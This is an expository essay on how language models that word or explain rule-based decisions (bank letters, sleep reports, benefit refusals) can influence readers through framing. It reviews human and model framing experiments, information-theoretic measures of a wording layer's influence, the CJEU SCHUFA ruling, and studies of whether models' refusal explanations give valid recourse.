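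Defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing, spare people the effort of choosing, but they also convey advice. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants playing the policymaker were more likely to make donation the default if they were willing to donate their own organs. Other participants inferred from a donation default that the policymakers thought people ought to donate.

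*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* describes a replication with 602 Americans. The researchers added a condition in which policymakers had set no default, and participants still drew conclusions about what the policymakers wanted. In *Choice Architecture 2.0*, Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) call this reasoning about the designer's beliefs and intentions "social sensemaking" and warn that it can backfire. For example, a reader who suspects a sales pitch may refuse insurance she would otherwise have bought.

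In the loan example, the bank's rules set the default to no insurance, and the model can't state a different default without making the letter false. It can still write either "to add your cover, just tick the box" or "if you decide that you want insurance, you may request it". Both could be accurate, but the first treats buying insurance as the expected next step.

### How much influence is left

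A formula makes the idea of a complete split more exact. It is an illustration rather than an established measure, though its parts are standard information theory. Let D be the decision record, T the text that the reader receives and A what she then does. The split is complete when

P(A | T, D) = P(A | D).

This means that anyone who knows the record can predict the reader's action just as well without seeing her letter. When the letter does improve the prediction, its remaining influence is the *conditional mutual information*, I(A;T | D). This is how much knowing the letter reduces uncertainty about the action, in bits, for someone who already knows the record. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

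The number of texts that the system accepts puts a ceiling on this quantity. If the system accepts N texts for a record, then

I(A;T | D) ≤ H(T | D) ≤ log₂ N,

where H(T | D) is the uncertainty about which text the system will send. With a form letter, N is 1 and the ceiling is zero. With two letters it is one bit, and with 1,024 it is ten. But the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit anyway, so for a choice like buying insurance the ceiling stops being informative as soon as there are two letters. Cutting the accepted texts from a million to a hundred guarantees nothing by itself.

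Suppose that the bank sends two letters equally often, and that 20 percent of the readers of one and 60 percent of the readers of the other buy insurance. Overall, 40 percent buy it. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If we don't know the letter, the uncertainty about a purchase is h(0.4) = 0.971 bits. Knowing the letter reduces it to the average of h(0.2) and h(0.6), which is 0.846 bits. The leftover influence is the difference, about 0.12 bits.

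The letters' purchase rates differ by 40 percentage points, even though this figure is far below the ceiling of one bit. The figure is low because whether one reader bought a policy is weak evidence of which letter she got. Someone guessing the letter from that evidence would be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the bank cares about total sales, and it sells 400 more policies for every 1,000 people who receive the more effective letter instead of the other.

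Smaller effects look even more harmless in bits. In the earlier example, the difference between 30 sales per hundred protection letters and 20 per hundred cost letters is about 0.01 bits. Over 100,000 letters, those ten percentage points amount to 10,000 policies, for which customers would pay €8.64 million over four years. A bank that wants to limit the influence of wording should set the limit in percentage points or euros.

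A more serious weakness is that the formula depends on how often the system sends each letter. If the model sends the more effective letter 99 percent of the time, the leftover influence falls to about 0.005 bits, even though the model is now influencing nearly every reader. If it always sends that letter, the figure is zero, the same as for a form letter. To measure the wording's effect, the bank still needs to assign the letters at random, regardless of which one the model would have sent, and compare the results.

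### The same rules with a more capable model

Now suppose that applicants come in two equally common types. Some worry about falling ill, and others watch their budgets. The system accepts two letters, one that opens with the cover for illness and one that opens with the price of 60 cents a day. The shares who buy insurance are again invented:

| Reader | Illness letter | Price letter |
|---|---|---|
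| Worried about illness | 60% | 20% |
| Watching the budget | 20% | 60% |

A model that can't tell the readers apart sells insurance to 40 percent of them, whichever letter it sends. A model that identifies each reader's type and sends the matching letter sells it to 60 percent. The rules, record, price and accepted letters are the same in both cases, so the additional 20 points come entirely from the model's ability to tell readers apart.

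A model can gain from tailoring its wording even if it only sometimes recognizes a reader's type. If it identifies the type correctly with probability q, the share of readers who buy is 20 + 40q percent. Guessing gives 40 percent, being right three times in four gives 50 percent, and perfect recognition gives 60 percent. A model that gets better at recognizing readers can therefore become more influential without any change to the decision layer, though persuasion trials are needed to find out how much real models gain by tailoring.

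An ordinary test of the two letters would miss this. If the bank sent them out at random, 40 percent of the people who got each letter would buy insurance, and the bank would conclude that the wording didn't matter. The tailoring model's sales records wouldn't show the effect either, since 60 percent of the people who got each letter bought insurance. The bank would have to compare the letters within each type of reader, which requires knowing the types. A simpler test is to send some applicants the letter that the model chooses for them and others a fixed letter. Here, 60 percent of the first group would buy insurance, compared with 40 percent of the second.

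The bank can also limit what the model knows. A model that reads an applicant's whole application might learn that she has just had a child, which could suggest what she worries about. In this example, the decision record has no direct information about her worries, so showing the model only that record keeps q close to one half. This protection may weaken as models improve, because a better model might infer more from the size and length of a loan. A better model may also find an accepted letter that works on both types, and then it wouldn't need to know anything about the reader.

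### Whether any wording is neutral

There is a strong objection to treating any letter as the neutral one against which to measure the others, as the argument so far seems to do. Sher and McKenzie observe that every statement has infinitely many logically equivalent variants. A writer has to use one of them, and even the monthly price in the plain letter is such a choice. Leaving something out can also be informative, as when people drew conclusions about policymakers who had set no default. On this view, a model in the wording layer will always influence readers, and only the direction of that influence is in question.

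Wording doesn't reveal what a writer thinks if the reader knows the writer didn't choose it. Suppose a patient knows that a rule requires every doctor to say "85 percent survive and 15 percent die", whatever the doctor thinks of the treatment. Then P("A" | C) and P("A" | not C) are both 1, so hearing the sentence doesn't change the patient's estimate of C. The same is true of any fixed wording, even a one-sided one.

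A bank letter can do this by following three conventions. It gives both frames, uses numbers in place of words such as "only", and keeps to a fixed order. There is some evidence that giving both frames helps. In the example of the 600 people, Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when the safe option was described in full, as saving 200 people and not saving 400. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports research in which people made the most accurate decisions when they saw the survival rate, the death rate and the relative reduction in deaths together. The basketball experiment suggests also stating what is typical. An applicant who reads that similar insurance costs between €12 and €25 a month doesn't have to guess from the tone whether €18 is a lot.

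In framing experiments, researchers usually assign the descriptions at random, so the choice of frame carries no information. Participants still respond as if a speaker had chosen it. An applicant who doesn't know that the bank's letters follow a fixed form may also read meaning into the wording, so showing both frames is safer than fixing one by convention.

Conventions are also harder to write for *emphasis framing*, which means giving some true considerations more space or prominence than others. In one set of experiments, people read a doctor's estimate of the chances of a hypothetical operation. Those who read positive reasons for the estimate were more optimistic than those who read negative reasons for the same number. Showing the number in two frames would not have helped, because the reasons caused the difference. A bank could require letters to list every reason in the record in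 a fixed order, though each such rule makes the letters more like form letters.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note that framing effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. A reader can multiply €18 by 48, for example, but it would be odd to rely on her doing so when the system exists to save her from interpreting the record.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the goal is a letter that influences nobody, the objection is right, because undecided applicants will respond to something even in a form letter. But conventions can keep the *language model* from influencing applicants wherever they fix the wording. Any remaining influence then comes from the bank, which wrote the conventions and can be made to defend them. This is less than neutrality, but it is what separating decisions from wording was meant to achieve.

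### When a court looks past the formal decision

A related question about who makes a decision has come up in European law. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was refused credit on the basis of his score from SCHUFA, a German agency that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. He asked for information about the logic behind the score and wanted his data erased. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person consents or certain other conditions hold.

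The credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The CJEU disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, the National Law Review reports. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, where, according to Michalsons, the remaining question was whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

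The judgment is about scores, and it doesn't make a persuasive letter an automated decision. The applicant who reads the letter is also deciding for herself, whereas SCHUFA's score went to a lender deciding about someone else. A closer parallel to the score is the note that Handschuh and colleagues would have a model write for a human officer, labeled as deciding nothing. If officers approve nearly all the loans that the note supports and refuse nearly all the others, the label should probably make little difference under the court's reasoning. A bank could measure the note's influence by comparing officers' decisions on similar applications with and without it.

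## Framing experiments on people and on language models

In the invented loan example, one accurate letter sold ten more policies per hundred readers than another. Psychologists have measured real differences like this for more than forty years, usually by giving two groups the same facts in different words and counting what each group chooses. More recently, researchers have run the same experiments on language models. Those results matter wherever a model still judges something, such as when it reads an application or writes an assessment for a loan officer.

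### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first program would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 percent chose the first. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first program, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programs were the same, but only 22 percent of 155 students chose the first. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

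Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the usual estimates, in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. We can apply these to the disease, taking the probabilities at face value. In terms of lives saved,

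200^0.88 ≈ 106, but ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93,

so the safe program looks better. In terms of deaths,

−2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439, but ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418,

so the gamble looks better. The exact numbers mean little, but any exponent between 0 and 1 gives the same reversal.

Doctors and patients face choices like this with real treatments. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery is riskier at first but offers better long-term survival. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, but only 22 are alive after five years. Some participants read these survival figures, and others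 read the equivalent numbers of deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18 percent chose radiation when they read about survival and 44 percent when they read about deaths. Reducing deaths from 10 to none evidently seems a bigger improvement than increasing survivors from 90 to 100. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than for patients.

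All three groups also found surgery more attractive when McNeil and colleagues gave life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at each point in time. A model could have a similar effect by choosing which of several true statistics to put in a letter.

Researchers still dispute whether such choices are errors or reasonable inferences from the wording, but in one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments the presentation clearly led people to a worse result. They gave 150 students two choices on the same page. In the first, most students preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, most preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three percent made both of these choices, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a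 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 students saw the options already combined, all chose the better combination. A letter that presents a loan and its insurance as two separate offers also leaves the applicant to combine them.

### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. In 1998, Kühberger pooled more than 100 framing studies with about 30,000 participants and found a d of 0.31. A 2018 update found 0.52, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, a correction that normally lowers an estimate. In the Many Labs project, where many laboratories repeated the disease problem and counted every result, the effect was 0.60.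 *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports 0.69, so people still responded to the wording during a real epidemic.

In more than 40 studies modelled closely on the disease problem, 63 percent of people chose the safe option when it was framed as a gain and 41 percent when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 points. A later project varied the subject, amounts, probabilities and layout, and the gap still averaged about 26 points.

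The disease problem offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with lives, which few bank letters do, and other kinds of framing have weaker support. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, in which positive wording (such as the percentage of lean meat instead of fat) greatly improved people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but barely changed their intentions (d = 0.05). Messages that stress the benefits of acting differ in persuasiveness from those that stress the harms of not acting by only about 0.10. For a bank that wants to know how many policies its letters sell, the figure for intentions is more relevant, and it suggests that "60 cents a day" may have a smaller effect than one would expect from the disease problem.

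Insurance can also be framed in different ways. Tversky and Kahneman mention a study of an imaginary vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People liked it less when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it worked completely against one of two equally common strains. Tversky and Kahneman expected insurance to behave similarly, because a policy can look like full protection from one named danger or like a modest reduction in the overall risk of losing money. The protection letter takes the first approach by promising help with illness and unemployment.

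### What makes the effect smaller

Careless reading doesn't explain the effect. *Online panels in social science research* reports results on the disease problem for several groups of online volunteers. In one panel, the gap was 27 points among people who passed a screening test and 23 among those who failed it. About a quarter of the workers on another site had seen the problem before, but this made no difference to the size of the effect. According to Kühberger, effects tend to grow under time pressure and shrink when experimenters make people deliberate, but personality, thinking style and skill with numbers predict very little. A bank therefore can't assume that framing won't affect its more careful or numerate customers.

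Changing the number format doesn't reduce the framing effect much either. In an experiment from *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two fictional drugs after reading how often scientists had replicated a finding. When the replication rate was 92 percent, 93 percent of readers chose a particular drug if the text gave the success rate, and 42 percent chose it if the text gave the failure rate. The effect was just as clear when the text used a format like "4 of 10" instead of a percentage.

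The most promising remedy is to state both the gains and the losses. The usual disease problem describes the gamble completely but gives only half of the safe option, either the 200 people who live or the 400 who die. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested every combination of full and partial descriptions on 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how many chose the gamble in some of the conditions.

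| What the text states | Worded as gains | Worded as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual version: half of the safe option, all of the gamble | 24% | 48% |
| Both options in full | 25% | 35% |
| Bad half of the safe option, good half of the gamble | 62% | 82% |
| Good half of the safe option, bad half of the gamble | 11% | 21% |

Full descriptions cut the gap from 24 points to 10. Earlier experiments, such as Kühberger's from 1995, had found that the gap disappeared, but most of them had fewer than 100 participants in the relevant groups and could easily have missed an effect of this size. DeKay suggests that part of the gap remains because "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", even though both describe failure. Only one of his models accounts for the remaining gap. It scores descriptions from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and gives "no people will be saved" a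 score of −1 but "400 people will not be saved" only −0.23. These scores predict that full descriptions will leave 39 percent of the usual effect, which is close to what he measured, although he fitted the scores to the same data.

The last two rows of the table matter more for a wording layer. Both use the word "saved" throughout the gains column, and every sentence in them is true. But the share of people who gambled changed from 62 to 11 percent depending on which half of the facts the text left out, a gap about five times as large as the one with full descriptions. A check for false statements alone would pass all of these texts. A rule that every option must be described with both its good and its bad outcomes would reject them, and code can enforce that rule if the decision record lists the outcomes.

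Showing people both framings doesn't guarantee a result between the two. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* describes an experiment with treatments like McNeil's. Compared with people who saw only the death rates, people who saw only the survival rates leaned towards surgery, and so did people who saw both. The combined version was consistent, but it still favoured surgery.

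### Vague chances and competing reasons

Letters often describe chances in words instead of numbers, and two phrases can mean the same probability while drawing attention to opposite outcomes. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed this in 1999 with a story about a woman considering a new migraine treatment. Some volunteers read that there was "some possibility" that it would help her, and others that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of roughly one in three, but the first draws attention to the treatment working and the second to its failing. About nine in ten of the volunteers who read "some possibility" advised her to try the treatment, compared with about a third of those who read "quite uncertain".

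This difference is larger than the one in the disease problem, and it is harder for a program to catch, because a second model that converts each phrase in the letter into a number would get about the same number from both. Rules can prevent the problem by requiring the letter to give the figure whenever the record has one. If the record has no figure, someone has to decide in advance which phrases the letters may use.

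Kühberger's example of emphasis framing is government help for the poor, which a writer can present as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. Most research on framing in news and politics studies emphasis framing. In a well-known 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students whose report focused on free speech were more willing to let the Klan hold its rally than those whose report focused on public order.

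In politics, people usually hear more than one side. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault later presented both considerations together and found that people mostly fell back on the values they already held. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that competing arguments don't always cancel out, because a strong argument beats a weak one even when people hear the weak one more often. So requiring one reason for the insurance and one against it doesn't necessarily make a bank's letters even-handed. If the model writes both reasons, it can make one strong and the other weak, and a model that writes better can do this more effectively.

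### The same test on language models

A language model's susceptibility to framing can't change the outcome if the model only words a finished decision, but it can if the model also makes judgements that the rules rely on or advises the person who decides. Such a system should treat an applicant who writes that she has a 60 percent chance of keeping her job the same as one who writes that she has a 40 percent chance of losing it.

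In October 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights in which someone considers a consequential step that may or may not work out. Each scenario came with four chances of success, from 20 to 80 percent. One version gave the chance of success and another the chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to say whether the person should go ahead, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

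Changing the wording changed the answer in 32 percent of cases, ranging from 22 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 42 out of 6,644. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and at least 92 percent of them went in the cautious direction, most often from "uncertain" to "no". These changes could still matter a great deal. If a bank sends "uncertain" applications to a loan officer and refuses those marked "no", an applicant could be refused without a loan officer's review because she described her prospects gloomily.

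Ordinary randomness can't explain this. In a follow-up with three of the models, two answers to the same prompt differed 7 percent of the time, while answers to prompts with opposite wordings differed 34 percent of the time. But most of the scenarios have no right answer, so the experiment measures the consistency of the advice and not its quality.

The models' explanations changed along with their answers. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced them. Responses to prompts that gave the chance of failure conveyed more risk, scoring 3.5 against 3.2 on a five-point scale, and pushed the reader more firmly towards a course of action, by about the same margin. These models were giving their own advice, but the framing of the input may well affect a wording layer in the same way. If the decision record stores a 10 percent risk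 of default instead of a 90 percent chance of repayment, the letter could sound grimmer even though nobody chose that tone.

Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the changes from 34 to 7 percent, which is no more than the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability and ignore the wording only reduced them to 23 percent. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued in the 1980s that people's choices would be consistent if they first translated each problem into one standard form, but that people don't do this unprompted. In a system with a decision record, code can do this translation for the model with almost no computation whenever the record contains a probability. With free text, something, usually another language model, first has to find the probability.

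*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used problems much closer to the original disease problem. Six models, answering without a reasoning step, chose between a safe option and a gamble. Before choosing, a model could read up to four cards with details such as costs, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the text described gains than when it described losses.

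| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, every model had a larger gap between the two wordings than the 22 to 26 points typical of people. With four cards, the gap fell to 10 points or less in four models, but GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to the wording than it had been with none. The smaller gaps don't prove that information protects a model from framing. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they pushed models towards the safe option under either wording, and nearly all the models already chose it under the gain wording. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two.

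Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the problems to 198 students, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. When they opened at most one, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time in the gain problems and 49 percent in the loss problems. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. The students always saw the gain problems first, about an outbreak and a reserve fund, and then the loss problems, about a storm and a wildfire. The gap could therefore come from the topics or from fatigue rather than the framing, which makes the students a poor baseline for the models.

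Emphasis also affects models' choices. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote thousands of moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to stress values that favoured the option a model had first rejected. Three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, changed their choice in 36 to 47 percent of cases. Paraphrases with no intended slant changed the choice in 18 to 22 percent, so nearly half of the apparent effect was probably instability. More vivid wording changed choices no more often than paraphrasing did.

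These rewrites were meant to alter only the emphasis, but some failed on fidelity. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the post is harmful. A model that changes its decision when that claim is removed isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide the best evidence that framing matters less for stronger models, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 people a small set of choices, such as between an 80 percent chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $3,500, and then the same choices with the amounts as losses. Switching from gains to losses had little effect on models trained to reason through problems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1, more than it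 affected people. The same difference appeared between open models from the same family, which suggests that training in mathematical reasoning causes it.

But this experiment changed the outcomes themselves, since losing $5,000 is a different outcome from winning it, whereas the disease problem describes the same outcomes in different words. Anyone who cares only about the average result can also make each choice by arithmetic. An 80 percent chance of $5,000 is worth $4,000 on average, which is better than $3,500 as a gain and worse as a loss. A model that does this calculation will look consistent. In the disease problem the averages are equal, and in most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios there is nothing to calculate, because the answer depends on how much the person wants the benefit and fears the failure.

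On those scenarios, the reasoning models did no better than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues found largely insensitive to framing, changed its advice in 33 percent of cases in Zhang and colleagues' main test. GPT-5 also changed its advice in 33 percent, and the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini in 29 percent. Reasoning seems to protect a model from framing effects when it leads to a definite answer, and much less when the model has to weigh competing considerations.

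Size and age also don't reliably predict how sensitive a model is to framing. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest models tested, was the most sensitive in one experiment and still had the largest gap after reading the cards in another. The much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice in 23 percent of cases, about a third as often as GPT-4o-mini. But when Zhang and colleagues rephrased a sample of the questions as ordinary conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice in 32 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 14 percent, which reversed their order. GPT-4.1 had a larger gap than the older GPT-4o before reading any cards and a smaller one afterwards. The results don't show sensitivity declining steadily with capability, but none of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so it may have fallen since.

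The type of task given to the model probably matters more. In Nair and colleagues' experiment on baggage fees, the customer's tone hardly affected the best model when it only had to list facts for a solver. Wording can have far more effect when a model is asked for a judgement. A bank that can't avoid a field requiring judgement could submit each explanation twice, once in terms of what might go right and once in terms of what might go wrong, and send the application to an officer whenever the answers differ.

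## Tests of models that explain decisions made by rules

When fixed code makes a decision, researchers can work out exactly what a correct explanation must contain, so a program can check thousands of explanations without human readers. Checking is much harder when a language model explains its own decision, because nobody knows for certain what led the model to it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation.

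Systems with that separation still differ in how much information the code gives the model. The code can supply every fact that belongs in the text, or only the rules and the verdict, in which case the model has to work out which rules led to the verdict.

### Sleep reports

*Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) tested a program that turns sleep-tracker data into a short report for the user. Code compares each measurement with the user's usual value and ranks the measurements to pick the one worth reporting. It then checks which possible causes, such as alcohol or stress, have enough support in the user's log, and summarizes the results as a compact set of facts. A language model writes the report from those facts in a single call.

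For one night in February 2026, the code picked heart-rate variability, which trackers use as a sign of recovery. It was 34.2 milliseconds, 17 percent below the user's usual 41.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the title "Your recovery looks different", stated the drop correctly and copied causes the code had supplied. It also suggested ten minutes of muscle relaxation. The facts printed with the example include no such advice, so the model probably added it. The experiment didn't measure the quality of such advice.

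The study tested six models on 280 nights of data from 20 users and measured three kinds of mistake. A number is wrong if the data doesn't support it. For example, one report put a user's sleep at 1 hour 38 minutes below average when the true difference was 1 hour 9 minutes. A choice of measurement is wrong if it breaks the company's ranking rule, which the models also received. A cause is unsupported if the user's log contains too little evidence for it.

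Cheng and colleagues used a method called layer replacement to find out which steps need code. They had a language model do one step, kept the earlier steps in code, and counted the mistakes in the finished reports. The table gives averages over the six models. In the last row, the model did every step from a single prompt that included examples and the ranking rule.

| What the model does besides writing | Wrong numbers | Wrong measurement | Unsupported causes |
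|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Compares measurements with usual values | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Ranks the measurements | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
| Finds the causes | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Packs the facts for the writer | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Everything, in one prompt | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |

When code did all the analysis, even the worst model got only 2 percent of its numbers wrong. Each step failed in a different way when a model did it instead of code. Bad comparisons also led to bad choices of measurement, presumably because the ranking was then based on wrong figures.

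The handoff, in the fifth row, is the least obvious source of error. Code had already computed every number, made the ranking and checked the causes, and the model only had to repackage the results for the model that wrote the report. This step alone raised the share of reports with an unsupported cause from 0.5 to 10.7 percent. A designer who lets a model tidy up the decision record before another model reads it takes a similar risk.

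The most expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the worst at finding causes. When it handled that step, 43.6 percent of the reports contained an unsupported cause, compared with 10.3 percent for GPT-5 nano, the cheapest. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters also did worse than its open model with 20 billion. Perhaps a stronger model generates more plausible causes. But when Sonnet 4.6 did the whole task from one prompt, only 0.7 percent of its reports contained an unsupported cause, so asking a model specifically for causes seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

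Ranking showed no trend. Every model broke the ranking rule in 62 to 72 percent of reports when it took over that step. The written version of the rule may be the problem, since such different models failed about equally often. Similarly, four models of very different sizes got identical scores on income tax.

All three authors work at Eight Sleep, which makes the product, and they judge correctness by the company's own code. If the code selects heart-rate variability, a report about deep sleep counts as a mistake even if deep sleep mattered more that night. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with their rules, not medical quality. They also describe their pipeline as cheaper than the alternatives, but in their results the single prompt with examples costs slightly less for every model.

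### Why a true reason can be useless

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough, but its assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules, the application and the verdict, and explained that the family's assets were over the limit. This is true, and the model cited the right regulation, but it left out the home. If the family gets its assets under the limit and applies again, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

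Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval, while the person still asks for the same thing. (Someone refused permission to edit a document can't solve the problem by asking to read it instead.)

The definition has an exact form. Call a set of facts a reason if those facts alone guarantee a refusal, whatever the rest of the application contains, and no smaller part of the set would. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be all the reasons for a refusal, leaving out the facts that define the request, and let C be the cited facts that the person may change. The explanation has recourse validity if and only if

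C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that the cited facts include at least one fact from every reason. If they miss a reason completely, that reason still forces a refusal, however much the person changes. The housing family has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, and an explanation that cites only the assets misses the second.

An explanation that gives only one true reason is enough for recourse validity when all the reasons share a fact. Suppose a bank refuses loans when monthly debts exceed 40 percent of income or when income is less than three times the rent. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, owes €900 and pays €800 in rent, so the bank refuses her under both rules. The reasons are {income, debts} and {income, rent}. If the bank tells her only that her debts are too high for her income, the explanation has recourse validity because income belongs to both reasons. If she earned €2,400,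 her debts would be 37.5 percent of her income, her income would be exactly three times her rent, and the bank would approve the loan.

Arunkumar turned seven real rule systems into code and used it to go through every combination of facts that leads to a refusal. Three of the systems contain US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four control access to documents, code and computer clusters. In six of the seven systems, in 95 to 100 percent of the refusals that had two or more reasons, no single reason was enough. The exception was a code-hosting system whose reasons all involve the user's role, as the bank's reasons all involve income. These percentages count every combination equally, so they don't measure how many real applicants have several reasons against them.

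### How often models leave out a reason

Arunkumar then had 20 models explain refusals from these systems. They ranged from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model saw the request, the policy and the verdict, and with the standard prompt it wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. The standard prompt and several variants produced 141,750 explanations in total. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and code checked whether changing them could lead to an approval. This automated check agreed with Arunkumar's own labels on 95 percent of the 200 explanations he labelled by hand.

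The table shows how often the explanations had recourse validity. The middle column covers four open models, three with step-by-step reasoning switched on and one with it set to high effort.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Open models, reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

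More capable models give valid recourse more often. Across the 15 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation between that score and recourse validity was 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On refusals that mostly had several reasons, the five frontier models gave valid recourse 92 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 70 percent for the small open models.

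Despite the correlation, five models with nearly equal scores on the capability index ranged from 40 to 97 percent. Reasoning accounts for much of this variation. With it, the four open models in the middle column rose from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent, although their explanations cited at most one more fact on average.

Refusals with four or more reasons remain difficult because a valid explanation must cite about 4.5 facts on average. At low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna each gave valid recourse in 76 percent of these cases, so Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol must have averaged about 96 percent. At high effort, Sonnet reached 93 percent and Luna 88, but Haiku only 78. The test included only 34 such refusals and left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may have closed the gap.

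An extra sentence in the prompt asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve. Gemma-3-12B went from 23 to 84 percent. The explanations also became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Asking what the person would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models given that instruction.

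### Which checks notice a missing reason

The housing explanation passes a decision-word check because it correctly reports a refusal. It also passes a simple test of whether it names a true reason. A read-back check detects the missing reason only if the decision record lists both.

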